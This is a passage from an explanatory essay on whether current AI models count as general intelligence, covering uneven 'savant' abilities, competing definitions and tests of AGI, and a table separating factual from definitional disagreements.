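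Uneven abilities don't make today's AI models specialists. A specialist does few things, whereas these models do a great many, at very different levels. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the philosopher Susan Schneider's term "savant" system for AI that is superhuman in some areas and far below people in others. They also point out that people depend on a narrow range of conditions. Nearly all our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea, but it would be unfair to conclude that we lack general intelligence. Likewise, a language model's failure without electricity in a desert would be no evidence of how intelligent it is.

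A model with uneven abilities is harder to rely on, because it may solve a difficult tax problem but not retain what the client said last week.

### Has general intelligence arrived?

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego argue that AI already has general intelligence. They define this as enough breadth and depth across different fields, without requiring perfection or mastery of every subject, since no human has either. Their evidence includes a 2025 version of the Turing test, in which judges chat with a person and a machine and decide which is which. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time.

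Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig took the same position in 2023, arguing that the language models of that year were already AGI because they could discuss a vast range of topics, use several languages and learn from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that a general system must also perform well, and that a model that can attempt maths but often gets it wrong isn't good enough. They also thought that the Turing test mostly shows how easily people are fooled. Their objection about maths is much weaker now, but their objection to the Turing test is still a good reason not to rely on Chen's 73%.

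Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, sets a higher standard. Morris and colleagues quote his definition of AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". In 2022 he proposed five tests:

- understanding a film
- understanding a novel
- cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen
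- writing a 10,000-line program without bugs
- turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols

Marcus also contributed to Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, by which GPT-5 was only a little over halfway there. In October 2025, the group thought AI was unlikely to score 100% within a year.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject Chen's conclusion for a different reason. They say command of language isn't enough for intelligence, and mention a test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Chen and his colleagues anticipated this objection, noting that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and a synthesised voice, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. The example shows that someone can be intelligent without moving much, but it is weaker as a defence of language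 models, because Hawking had grown up able to move normally and could still see.

Much of this argument is about how to define AGI. Two researchers who watched a model work in an accounts office for a month might agree about everything it got right and wrong, and still disagree about whether it was AGI because they defined the term differently. They might also disagree about a fact, such as whether the model would remember in the fourth week a correction from the first. Watching it for the month would show who was right.

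| Disagreement | Fact or definition? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can models learn any new task as efficiently as people? | Fact | Private tests in formats that developers haven't seen |
| Can they keep learning over weeks of work? | Fact | Following the same model through a long job |
| Are they as reliable as a competent person? | Fact | Giving both the same work and counting the mistakes |
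| Does AGI have to cook or make coffee? | Definition | Deciding whether physical goals count |
| Is a stored conversation part of the model's memory? | Definition | Deciding where the agent ends and its tools begin |
| Does AGI have to match people at everything? | Definition | Choosing a threshold |

The two kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse because people often change their definition after seeing a new result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore recommends agreeing on a definition before judging whether a system meets it. It rates the "Levels of AGI" grid highly for treating generality separately, and says that having several levels makes it harder to change the standard later. But nobody has set rules for revising the grid's levels or tests. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has stopped expecting a clear answer, and said in 2024 that he no longer thinks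 of AGI as "a moment in time" (quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*).

Malone compared computers with a five-year-old, and in 2018 the child had the wider range of abilities on almost any sensible list of tasks. A current language model can discuss far more subjects than the child and do many kinds of skilled work that she can't. But unlike the model, she can pick up a toy, find her way around a new playground and remember tomorrow what she learned today. Which of them is more general now depends on how much weight we give to physical abilities and lasting memory.
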